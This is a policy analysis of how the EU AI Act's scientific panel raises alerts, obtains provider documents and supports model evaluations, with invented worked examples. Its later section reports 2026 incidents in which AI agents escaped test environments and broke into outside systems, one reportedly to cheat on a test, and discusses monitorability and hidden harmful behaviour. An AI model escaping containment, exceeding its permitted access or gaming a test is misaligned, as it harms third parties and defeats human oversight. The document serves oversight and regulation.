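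Neither problem should matter much in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. The panel could also cite both grounds in one alert if it had evidence for both. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but must wait six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article.

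The Commission can use any of these powers without an alert, and it does not have to use them after receiving one, because Article 90 provides only that it "may". Recital 163 has stronger wording, describing alerts as something that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital cannot make their use mandatory. In autumn 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests that included questions from the panel, and the Commission did not mention an alert in its account of this work.

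### An invented example of the risk ground

Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose model throughout the EU. On 3 May a panel member who studies cyberattacks gives the model some common security tools and asks it to break into a test copy of a hospital records program. The model succeeds in seven of ten attempts, whereas its previous version never did. Two other members repeat the test and record six and eight successes. Hospitals in nine member states use the program.

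The members now have a plausible case. The possible break-in is a concrete harm, the tests link it to one version of one model, and the program is used in nine countries, which makes the risk European in scale. They draft an alert with the test results, the list of countries and the company's contact details.

Five panel members cannot vote because of ties to the company, and nine others do not respond. Of the 46 who vote, 34 are in favour and 12 against, so the alert passes with three votes to spare. The panel sends it on 17 May. A week later the AI Office asks for the full test records. It receives them on 27 May, and the new deadline is 10 June.

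On 8 June the AI Office informs the Board, asks the company what it knew about the model's hacking ability before release, and begins planning its own evaluation. Just over five weeks have passed since the first test. The members spent two of them on further tests, drafting and the vote, and the AI Office had the alert for the other three.

### An invented example of the classification ground

Suppose a young company releases a model with 100 billion parameters and does not notify the Commission. A panel member notices that the model performs about as well on science and programming benchmarks as several models in the systemic-risk class. The member suspects that its training used more than 10^25 operations.

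The company has not published the figure, but there is a common rule of thumb for estimating it: multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. (Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text.) The member believes that the company used 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25

The estimate is above the threshold, and the member drafts an alert. Forty members vote, 29 in favour and 11 against. Nearly three-quarters of the voters support the alert, but it fails because it needs 31 votes in favour. The chair encourages more members to vote and holds another vote two weeks later. This time 36 vote in favour and 14 against, and the panel sends the alert.

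Four days later, another member finds a technical note showing that the company used only 12 trillion tokens. The corrected estimate is 7.2 × 10^24, below the threshold, so the panel can no longer rely on the legal presumption. The benchmark results and the model's use by thousands of European businesses remain relevant. Because the correction changes the main argument, the chair arranges a third vote before the panel submits the alert, and 33 members agree.

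The AI Office could reasonably pursue the alert or decline to. In this example, it decides that the model's strong performance and wide use justify a closer look, so it informs the Board and asks the company for its compute records, test results and number of users. If the answers support the panel's view, the Commission can designate the model even though its training compute was below the threshold.

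### Is the majority a safeguard or a brake?

The Commission's 2024 draft required a qualified majority, meaning some share larger than half. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was unnecessary, because an alert does not automatically lead to designation, and that it could cause deadlock or long deliberations. The Commission accepted a simple majority in the final regulation, but required it to be a majority of all members.

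The stated reason for the majority rule was an alert's "possible implications" for the provider. News of a warning from 60 experts could worry customers and investors before anyone had checked the evidence. The panel regulation gives the provider no right to comment before the vote. If the Commission later proposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, but the provider's right to see the case file does not cover the panel's internal documents. The majority rule is therefore one of the few protections a provider has at this stage.

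Counting all the members also prevents a small group from acting for the whole panel. If a majority of the votes cast were enough and only 15 people voted, eight could issue an alert in the name of 60. The Institute noted in 2024 that the rule also gives the panel's European members the decisive say. They hold 49 of the 60 seats, so they can adopt an alert without the 11 members from elsewhere.

Needing 31 supporters can delay an urgent warning. Most members have full-time jobs at universities or other organisations, and at any time some will be travelling, teaching or ill. Finding enough supporters within a few days could be difficult even if hardly anyone disagreed. A delay of that length would matter in the hospital software example.

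In the Commission's defence, members can telephone the AI Office on the first day, and it can start work on its own authority. If the AI Office is willing to listen, a slow vote therefore delays only the formal warning. But an informal call does not start the two-week period, so the formal alert is most useful, and a slow vote most harmful, when the AI Office is reluctant or busy. The panel could add an urgent electronic vote to its rules of procedure with the secretariat's agreement, which would reduce the problem without weakening the majority requirement.

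### The power to close an alert

The AI Office can close an alert that 31 or more experts supported, and the regulation provides no appeal. A critic might worry that workload will influence this decision, because the office's evaluation unit is small and closing an alert takes less work than starting an investigation.

It makes sense to leave the decision with the AI Office because it has to consider the law, the evidence and the other cases that need its staff, while the panel's task is to give scientific advice. The Commission also has to defend its measures in court, so outside experts should not be able to force it to bring a weak case. After an alert is closed, the panel can send another with better evidence, and the Commission can return to the matter at any time.

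The lack of any duty to explain a closed alert is harder to defend. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for help or the panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The AI Office must also inform the Board before it launches measures, but not when it decides against them. It could therefore lawfully close an alert without telling the panel why or telling the member states at all. A short written explanation to both would take little time and would help the panel write better alerts.

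### Secrecy and publication

The public may never learn that an alert was raised. The regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish includes the panel's opinions and recommendations, but not alerts. Elsewhere, the regulation almost always treats alerts separately from opinions, although one could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion because warning the AI Office is among the panel's tasks under Article 68. Even opinions can stay secret to protect confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

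In 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to publish alerts without details that would identify the model or provider, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision on each one. It argued that outside researchers could then check and build on the panel's work, and that businesses using a model could prepare for its possible designation. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

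Publishing an alert about the hospital software immediately could show criminals which model to use and what to attack. Removing the company's name would not always help, because so few companies make the most capable models that specialists might easily guess which one the panel meant. These risks justify a delay more than they justify permanent secrecy. The AI Office could publish a summary once the provider had fixed the problem, or report each year how many alerts it had received and closed. Without at least those numbers, nobody outside the Commission can judge whether the system works.

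### Unpaid work on the panel's own initiative

Members are paid only as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested. They are not paid for alerts they start themselves, so the people who tested the hospital software and wrote up the results would have worked for free. This discourages warnings about problems that the AI Office has not noticed.

The Commission can reply that paying for self-chosen work would let members create tasks for themselves at public expense. It may also expect serious concerns to emerge from research members already do for their employers. That seems plausible for someone whose job is to test models, but a law professor or a specialist in discrimination would have to find time outside their regular work. The rule could therefore make alerts more likely to reflect the interests of organisations that already pay people to examine models. The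 AI Office could reduce this effect by formally requesting further work once members had shown it some initial evidence, but members would then need its approval for an investigation that the regulation allows them to begin on their own.

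## Assigning panel tasks, obtaining provider documents and evaluating models

Members can start an alert themselves, but much of the panel's other work will begin with a request from the AI Office. The Commission then decides which members handle the request.

### Choosing the team for a task

Under its panel regulation, the European Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task after consulting the panel's chair. It chooses them mainly for their expertise and availability, but must also consider conflicts of interest and security. It must consult members before appointing them, and members can express interest in a task.

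If the AI Office wants advice on whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the Commission might choose a biosecurity specialist as rapporteur, with a statistician and an expert in model testing as contributors. It would have good reason not to choose a member whose laboratory depends on grants from the model's developer, or one who has nowhere secure to keep sensitive biological data.

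The texts differ on who makes the appointment. The Commission decides under Article 7 of the regulation, the chair and the secretariat decide together under Recital 6, and the secretariat decides under the European Commission's 2025 call for experts. Because the secretariat consists of Commission departments, the difference matters mainly to the chair, who would share the decision under the recital but only has a right to be consulted under the article, which probably prevails.

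The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, checks that members carry out the tasks requested of them and processes national authorities' requests for help. It also proposes the panel's rules of procedure, which the members can adopt only with the secretariat's agreement. The regulation gives the panel no staff of its own, so the AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, also helps to write its rules and decide which members have a conflict.

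### Hearings, publication and confidentiality

The panel can hold hearings for its other tasks on the same terms as for alerts. The secretariat must normally publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation has a broad exception for the EU's "strategic interests". The call for experts is more precise and allows exceptions only on the grounds in the EU's law on public access to documents.

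The secretariat does not have to publish the names of the members assigned to each task. A reader can look up a member's declared research grants but may not be able to tell whether that member helped write an opinion about the company that paid them. Naming the rapporteur and contributors in each published opinion would solve this.

Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive information. These duties could be awkward for members who study the same models in their regular jobs. For example, a researcher who reads about a weakness in a provider's documents may later find it independently, and would have to show that any published result came from their own work.

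### What the panel can produce for the AI Office

Article 68(3) of the Act lists the panel's tasks. The table covers those that support the AI Office, with an invented product for each.

| Task | Example of a product |
|---|---|
| Alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks | A qualified alert about a model that can break into hospital software |
| Help develop tools and methods for evaluating models and systems | A benchmark of 200 tasks that measures how well a model finds software flaws |
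| Advise on classifying models with systemic risk | An opinion on whether a model below the computing threshold is as capable as models in the class |
| Advise on classifying various general-purpose models and systems | An opinion on whether a model that only writes software is versatile enough to count as general-purpose |
| Help develop tools and templates | A form on which providers explain how they measured their training compute |
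| Support the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure | An assessment of the test results behind a national ban on an AI system |

The Union safeguard procedure applies when a member state acts against an AI system and another member state or the Commission objects. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. The panel's other tasks under Article 68(3) involve helping national authorities.

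A useful benchmark has to measure how a model behaves as well as what it can do. A report by the Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that combines a model's capabilities with its results on safety benchmarks. For example, two models might be equally good at finding software flaws, but only one might refuse to attack a hospital. The Centre considers existing safety benchmarks to be still in development, so the panel's specialists could help develop them.

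The panel was still planning this work in late 2026. According to the European Commission, members discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluations and several kinds of risk, at a meeting on 23 November. The AI Office presented its priorities and invited members to suggest further topics.

### The route to a provider's documents

Some of this work needs information that only a model's developer has. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may require information from the provider of a general-purpose model if the panel makes a "duly substantiated request". Article 91(3) refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph covers selecting experts. The panel regulation correctly refers to Article 68(3), so the mistake should not cause problems.

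Suppose a rapporteur has to advise on whether a model's high score on a science benchmark reflects real ability. The model may have seen the questions and answers during training, and only the developer can search the training data for them. The rapporteur would obtain this information as follows:

1. The rapporteur writes a request that names the three team members and explains its purpose.
2. At least one-third of the panel's members authorise the rapporteur to send it. A full panel of 60 needs 20 members to agree; with three seats empty, 19 would be enough.
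3. The request shows that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information (necessity) and asks for no more than the task requires (proportionality). A request for all the training data would be too broad. A request for a list of benchmark questions found in that data would have a much better chance.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks, taking trade secrets into account. As with an alert, a request for more details restarts the period.
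5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a Commission decision that orders the provider to supply the information by a deadline. The provider risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
6. The rapporteur promises to use the information only for the stated purpose and describes how the team will protect it. The AI Office then gives the rapporteur and contributors secure access for a limited time, which it can extend.

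The panel can use Article 91(3) to seek information only from providers of general-purpose models. If it were helping a national authority with a hiring tool, it could ask for information about the underlying model, but it could not use the article to obtain documents from a firm that had only developed the tool.

### Where a request can fail

| Stage | Who controls it | How the request can fail |
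|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Commission | The task has no rapporteur to make a request |
| Authorisation | Panel members | Fewer than one-third agree |
| Assessment | AI Office | It finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate |
| Decision | AI Office and Commission | They accept the need but do not order the provider to answer |
| Reply | Provider | The answer is late, incomplete or misleading |
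| Access | AI Office | It foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality |

The appointment stage is a particular problem for work that members start themselves, because only an appointed rapporteur can request documents and the Commission does not have to appoint one. Members investigating a possible risk on their own initiative could therefore be unable to submit a request even if 40 panel members supported them.

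The rapporteur must also show that a refusal "will prevent" the task. Showing that the documents would make the advice more reliable is not enough. In the benchmark example, the AI Office could argue that the rapporteur should write new questions and test the model on those.

The panel has no right to the documents, even if its request is fully justified, because the AI Office only "may" prepare a decision. The Office must explain a refusal if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but the regulation requires no explanation if it accepts the request's merits and then does nothing. However, the Office must regularly report to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions on them, so member states would notice if it often refused or ignored the panel.

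Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so neither is an independent check on the other at the decision stage.

The regulation requires the rapporteur to describe the team's security arrangements before receiving access, but not before the Commission contacts the provider. A provider could therefore spend weeks collecting documents before the AI Office decides that the team cannot protect them. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for the description while it considers the request.

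If the request succeeds, only three people may read the documents. This protects the provider's secrets but makes it harder for the panel to decide collectively. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 supporters would have to trust a summary that leaves out confidential details. The AI Office could help by approving a version of the main findings that the whole panel may read.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

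Documents contain what a provider has chosen to measure and record. With an evaluation, the Commission can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for one, and the AI Office must consult the AI Board in either case:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, particularly after the panel has issued an alert about a risk.

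The panel can issue an alert about a risk from any general-purpose model, but the second ground covers only models in the systemic-risk class. If the model is not yet in that class, the Commission must either designate it first or rely on the compliance ground.

Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The access request must include the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines for refusing.

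The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The three non-profits whose open letter Uuk summarised that November urged the EU to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

### What evaluators can examine

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets the detailed rules for evaluations and also covers fines. It took more than a year to prepare. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that specialists had reviewed one another's model evaluations at a workshop that spring to inform the rules. The Commission then published a draft, and Uuk (2026) responded to it for the Future of Life Institute in April 2026 in *Feedback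 on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

The final rules list several forms of access that the Commission can demand but not the purpose of each, so the uses in the table are typical examples.

| Form of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API) | Send the model thousands of questions automatically and record its answers |
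| Internal access | Use tools or settings that customers do not have |
| Source code | Check how the company's software runs and filters the model |
| Model weights (its adjustable internal values) | Run a copy, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards are easy to remove |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine how the company runs the model and protects it from theft |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Observe the model's internal calculations and alter them during a test |

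The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can be as extensive as that of the company's own employees. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators may need this much because they must understand a model's internals to find latent risks. In a "black-box" test, the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. A model might behave well in every such test and still contain a harmful response that only an unusual phrase would activate.

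Under the rules, the Commission can also set minimum connection speeds for an evaluation, since a test that needs 100,000 answers is impossible if the model responds too slowly. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, because the company could otherwise see which questions they asked and adjust the model to do better on them.

Deeper access to a model increases the damage a leak could do. Someone who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without the provider's safeguards. The Commission must therefore check, before appointing outside experts, that they have adequate security arrangements or can use someone else's. An academic with a good test but no secure computers could still take part by using the Commission's or the provider's equipment.

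### Staff, panel members or other experts

The AI Office can use its own staff for an evaluation. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Mätzler said the post supports model testing and evaluation.

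The European Commission's list of panel members also includes Alessandro Abate. The rules require panel members to be independent of AI providers but not of the AI Office, so they do not obviously prevent a member from also advising the Office. But members may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work, as the Future of Life Institute points out in its guide. An adviser to the AI Office should probably stay out of decisions in which the panel questions the Office's evaluations.

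The European Commission's evaluation rules allow it to appoint panel members directly when it wants outside help. To appoint anyone else, it must publish a call for applications or use public procurement. The Commission can also use a call to create a standing list of experts, then choose from that list later without another selection procedure.

Appointing panel members directly is the quickest route, and they have already passed one independence check. But a serious evaluation may need engineers, secure computers and weeks of full-time work, which a specialist organisation can provide more easily than a professor with a full teaching schedule. It would be sensible for a panel member to design the test and for AI Office staff or a contractor to run it.

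For every outside evaluator, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources; previous evaluations for the Commission; and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider of the model being evaluated can give reasons for objecting to an evaluator but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the evaluator does not meet the criteria.

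### When an evaluator must leave a panel task

If the Commission appoints a panel member as an evaluator while they are already working on a task, it must assess whether the appointment could affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity in that task. If it concludes that the effect would be negative, the member must leave the task and another member takes over.

A panel member who is helping to write an opinion on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class should leave that task if the Commission asks them to evaluate the same model. Otherwise, they would have to judge the strength of their own test results and would know confidential details that the rest of the team could not see. A member who was designing a general template for reporting training compute could probably continue that work after being asked to evaluate a model.

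The rule covers only tasks the member has at the time of the appointment. It does not prevent the Commission from assigning the evaluator a related task a month later, or the evaluator from voting on an alert about the same model. The secretariat would have to handle those cases under the general rules on conflicts of interest.

### Standards for evaluators hired by providers

Providers of models with systemic risk also hire outside evaluators to help meet their own duties under the Act. The AI Office wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. It selected 20 organisations with experience in model evaluation or AI governance for the workshop, and experts from 19 took part.

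According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should know the subject they are testing, such as biology or cybersecurity, and have the skills to assess systemic risks. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally responded well to the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office described the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

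These standards do not apply to panel members or to experts whom the Commission appoints. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explicitly excluded both groups from the workshop's scope. But many of the same organisations could evaluate models for both providers and the Commission, and their contracts with providers may count against them when the Commission chooses evaluators. An organisation that earns most of its income from model developers may gain a lot of experience but become difficult for the Commission to appoint.

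The AI Office plans another workshop in January 2027, on "embedded evaluations". In these, outside evaluators work with a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade such evaluators, what they should be free to publish and whether individual evaluators should rotate. Rotation could stop evaluators from becoming too close to the company, but each replacement would need time to learn the company's systems.

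### How far can the panel investigate on its own?

How much a panel member can test independently depends largely on the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a member with enough computing power can run such a model, study its internal calculations and try to remove its safeguards without asking anyone. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, the member has only an ordinary customer's access. The company can see these tests and could suspend the member's account.

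Members also cannot learn much about a closed model's training data, its unreleased versions or incidents inside the company without the AI Office, which controls both the documents and access to the model. The panel has no formal right to demand an evaluation, but it can recommend one in an opinion or issue an alert.

There are good reasons for the AI Office to control compulsory access. An order to hand over trade secrets can seriously affect a company, and the Commission, not the panel, would have to defend it in court. A single office can also combine overlapping questions so that a provider does not receive nearly identical requests from the panel and the AI Office.

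The drawback appears when the panel and the AI Office disagree. If the AI Office has concluded that a closed model is safe, panel members who doubt this need the Office's help to obtain evidence that might prove it wrong. The one-third rule does not solve this problem, because it only lets the panel ask for that help.

Cooperation has been informal so far, as with the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. This is quicker than the formal route, but the panel regulation provides for access only to information the Commission has requested on the panel's behalf. Members who suggest questions for the AI Office to ask therefore have no guarantee of seeing the answers.

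## The panel's response to the 2026 loss-of-control incidents

The panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic were about incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, often using other software and the internet, with little human supervision. In a loss-of-control incident, an agent acts outside the limits its developer set.

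### What the companies disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan said the models were trying to cheat on the test and called this the first documented case of its kind. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar failure at Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

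Google followed on 18 September. One of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating this as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Soares also described an earlier incident, in May, in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report that the AI Act required. The AI Office depends on such reports because it does not routinely see what happens in companies' tests.

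### From the first requests to the November meeting

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin; the panel has recently met for the first time |
| Late August | The Commission sends its first information requests, to more than 30 companies |
| 9 October | The panel holds a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology |
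| October and November | The press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 23 November | The panel holds its second regular meeting, the first in person |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

The August requests were the Commission's first use of its new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They went to many companies and covered their general practices: how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

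The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an October interview with the German news agency dpa and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests.

Both American companies had already provided documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, and then made formal requests.

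The timing of the follow-up questions is less clear. Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, while in late November Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. There may have been two rounds of questions, or reporters may have learned of one round at different times.

### What the panel contributed

According to the European Commission, the special meeting on 9 October covered the loss-of-control incidents, the "monitorability" of models, and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how easily people can follow what a model is doing and why, for example by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same.

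After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. The European Commission listed what the requests asked OpenAI and Anthropic:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

According to the article that Uuk summarised, the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This closely matches the panel's October agenda, which suggests that the question came from panel members. But the Commission has not disclosed which questions the panel proposed, and its own staff could easily have thought of this one.

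The first question may be the most useful on the list. OpenAI had not reported the May incident, so the Commission had good reason to suspect that it did not know about every escape. A company that omits an incident from its answer now risks a fine for incomplete information, as well as any penalty for failing to report the incident.

On 23 November the panel turned to its own programme of work, and members discussed the scope of their first projects in five areas:

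- evaluations of models;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

The summer's incidents fall under both cyber risk and loss of control, since the agents escaped and then broke into other computers. The Commission mentions no finished opinion or recommendation on either subject in its account of the meeting. By then the members had served almost six months of their two-year term.

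### Has the panel issued a qualified alert?

No alert had become public by early December 2026. Neither the Commission's page on the panel nor its report on the November meeting mentions one.

The panel may still have sent an alert, since alerts can stay secret. The AI Office could have closed it or could still be considering it. The members could also have voted on a draft alert and fallen short of a majority.

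However, the panel had probably issued no alert by late November, although only the Commission or the panel can confirm this. If an alert had led to enforcement measures, the secretariat would have had to appoint a team to advise on them, but the November report describes a panel still deciding what its initial work should cover. The report also credits the panel for its questions. An alert would have been a more impressive contribution, so the Commission would have had some reason to mention it, though it might have kept quiet to protect an investigation.

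### How the two alert grounds fit the incidents

The panel could have made a good case on the first ground, a concrete identifiable risk at Union level, since the companies had admitted the break-ins. The harm was concrete because it had already happened, and the companies knew which models had caused it.

The European element is harder to establish, because Hugging Face is based in the United States and the Commission was still asking in the autumn whether the incidents had affected the EU. But an alert concerns the risk that a model poses, so the location of its first victims should not decide the matter. A model that can break into a company's servers in the United States can also break into servers in the EU. The Commission's notice on the start of enforcement, which 1848 reproduced, lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that providers must address.

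A harder problem is that the evidence comes from tests, and developers sometimes test a model's hacking ability without the safeguards they add for customers. An escape during such a test does not show that the public version would behave the same way. Panel members would have had to reproduce the behaviour with the public version or explain why its safeguards were unlikely to prevent it.

The second ground, classification, would have added little. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the safety and security commitments in the AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act. These commitments are for providers of models with systemic risk, so neither company seems to dispute that its leading models carry such risk. This ground would be more useful if the escaped model came from a smaller developer that had never notified the Commission.

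By October, even a successful alert might have changed little, because the AI Office had been sending information requests since August. An alert could have helped more in the first three weeks of August, before the requests went out. In the autumn, an alert would mainly have added pressure for the next step, an evaluation of the models.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exclusion of models still in research and development means it does not cover the incidents.

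Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around events such as "placing on the market". On this view, a model that has never left the laboratory is not yet a product, even if it causes damage. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times similarly concluded that it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

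The available remedies support this reading. The AI Office can ask a provider to recall a model, take it off the EU market or make it less widely available there, but these steps have little effect on a model that the provider has not released. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, is confident that the AI Office has the powers it needs, but even he spoke of recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

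The Commission answers that providers' duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, so this covers everything that happens in the laboratory before release. The Commission also argues on practical grounds that a provider's duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model would come too late if it began only on release, because the model could escape before then.

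Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a narrower version of the argument. They accepted that the Act exempts research but said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then penalise the company for poor precautions without treating the test itself as a regulated activity. The Commission's position on the May incident is consistent with this argument, because OpenAI could have failed to file a required report only if the reporting duty covered an escape from a test.

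Both sides may be right about different models. Suppose a company tests a model in May, the model escapes, and the company releases it in September. The Commission can reasonably treat the May test as part of the life of a product now on the market and ask whether the company took proper account of the escape before release. If the company abandons the model instead, the Commission's case is much weaker, because it would be enforcing product rules against something that never became a product.

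This leaves a loophole. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model involved and switched to another. He suggested checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. He also wanted regulators to clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Whether such a limit would work is a technical question, so the panel could usefully advise on it.

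Stan's article describes Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face case, as OpenAI's flagship. If customers could already use Sol or a close version of it, the exemption would be harder to invoke than for a purely experimental model. The dispute will probably stay open until the Commission bases a decision on its reading and a company challenges that decision in court.

### Complaints about the pace of enforcement

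Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, told a Politico podcast that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology changing as fast as AI. According to Uuk's summary, he said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who is liable for harm caused by AI.

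Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the three non-profit organisations behind November's open letter to the European Council. They argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during the year because the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous hacking abilities. They also said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, which the Commission was still trying to establish. They asked the EU to enforce the Act fully and to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

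The Commission replied that the law was adequate. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower AI development. On the day of the panel's special meeting, Virkkunen told Reuters that legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. She added that the panel's recommendations would inform the guidance companies receive on evaluating their models. The interview appeared in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

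This does not address Voss's complaint, which was about speed and working methods. A law can be adequate even if its regulator enforces it slowly. The record on speed is mixed. The AI Office sent its first requests about three weeks after gaining the power to do so, which is quick for a new regulator in August. More than three months later, the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. It had announced no evaluation of either company's models. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, and could end in a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

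### Advice without an alert

The panel got its questions into formal requests, backed by possible fines, within seven weeks of the special meeting. Public accounts mention neither a vote nor a written statement of reasons. An alert would probably have taken longer. The panel had met only once before October, and its members would have had to agree on a text about incidents that only the companies could fully describe. Helping to write the questions was a sensible use of the 60 experts because the main need was for information.

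The informal route also set no deadline, created no formal record of the panel's view, and let the AI Office ignore any question it disliked. An alert would have recorded that a majority of the members suspected a particular model of posing a specific risk. If the Commission closes these cases without action, nobody outside it will be able to tell whether the panel agreed.

The incidents were also an easy case for informal advice, because the companies had admitted them, newspapers around the world had covered them, and Virkkunen opened the special meeting. The events of autumn 2026 do not show how well the panel would do if it found a danger that the AI Office did not know about or take seriously. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the panel's advice while the full questions and the replies remain confidential. The Commission's accounts describe help only to the AI Office and mention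 no national authority that asked the panel for support.

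## How a national authority requests help from the panel

The panel's first work was for the AI Office, but national enforcers can also ask for its help. Four overlapping provisions of the AI Act cover these requests, and the panel regulation sets out a request procedure for only one of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of all four.

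### The four legal routes

| Provision | Who can ask | What the help is for |
|---|---|---|
| Article 68(3)(b) | A market surveillance authority | Its own market surveillance |
| Article 68(3)(c), with Article 74(11) | Not specified | Joint work on high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states |
| Article 68(3)(d), with Article 81 | The AI Office | Reviewing a disputed national measure |
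| Article 69 | A member state | Its own enforcement of the Act |

An authority investigating one product in its own country would normally rely on Article 68(3)(b). Article 14 of the panel regulation contains the procedure.

Either a national authority or the Commission can propose a joint investigation into a cross-border case, and the AI Office helps to coordinate it. If an AI system for sorting emergency calls failed in three countries, their authorities could share one team of experts. The Act does not specify who asks the panel to join. An authority taking part could probably make the request under Article 14, since a joint investigation is a form of market surveillance.

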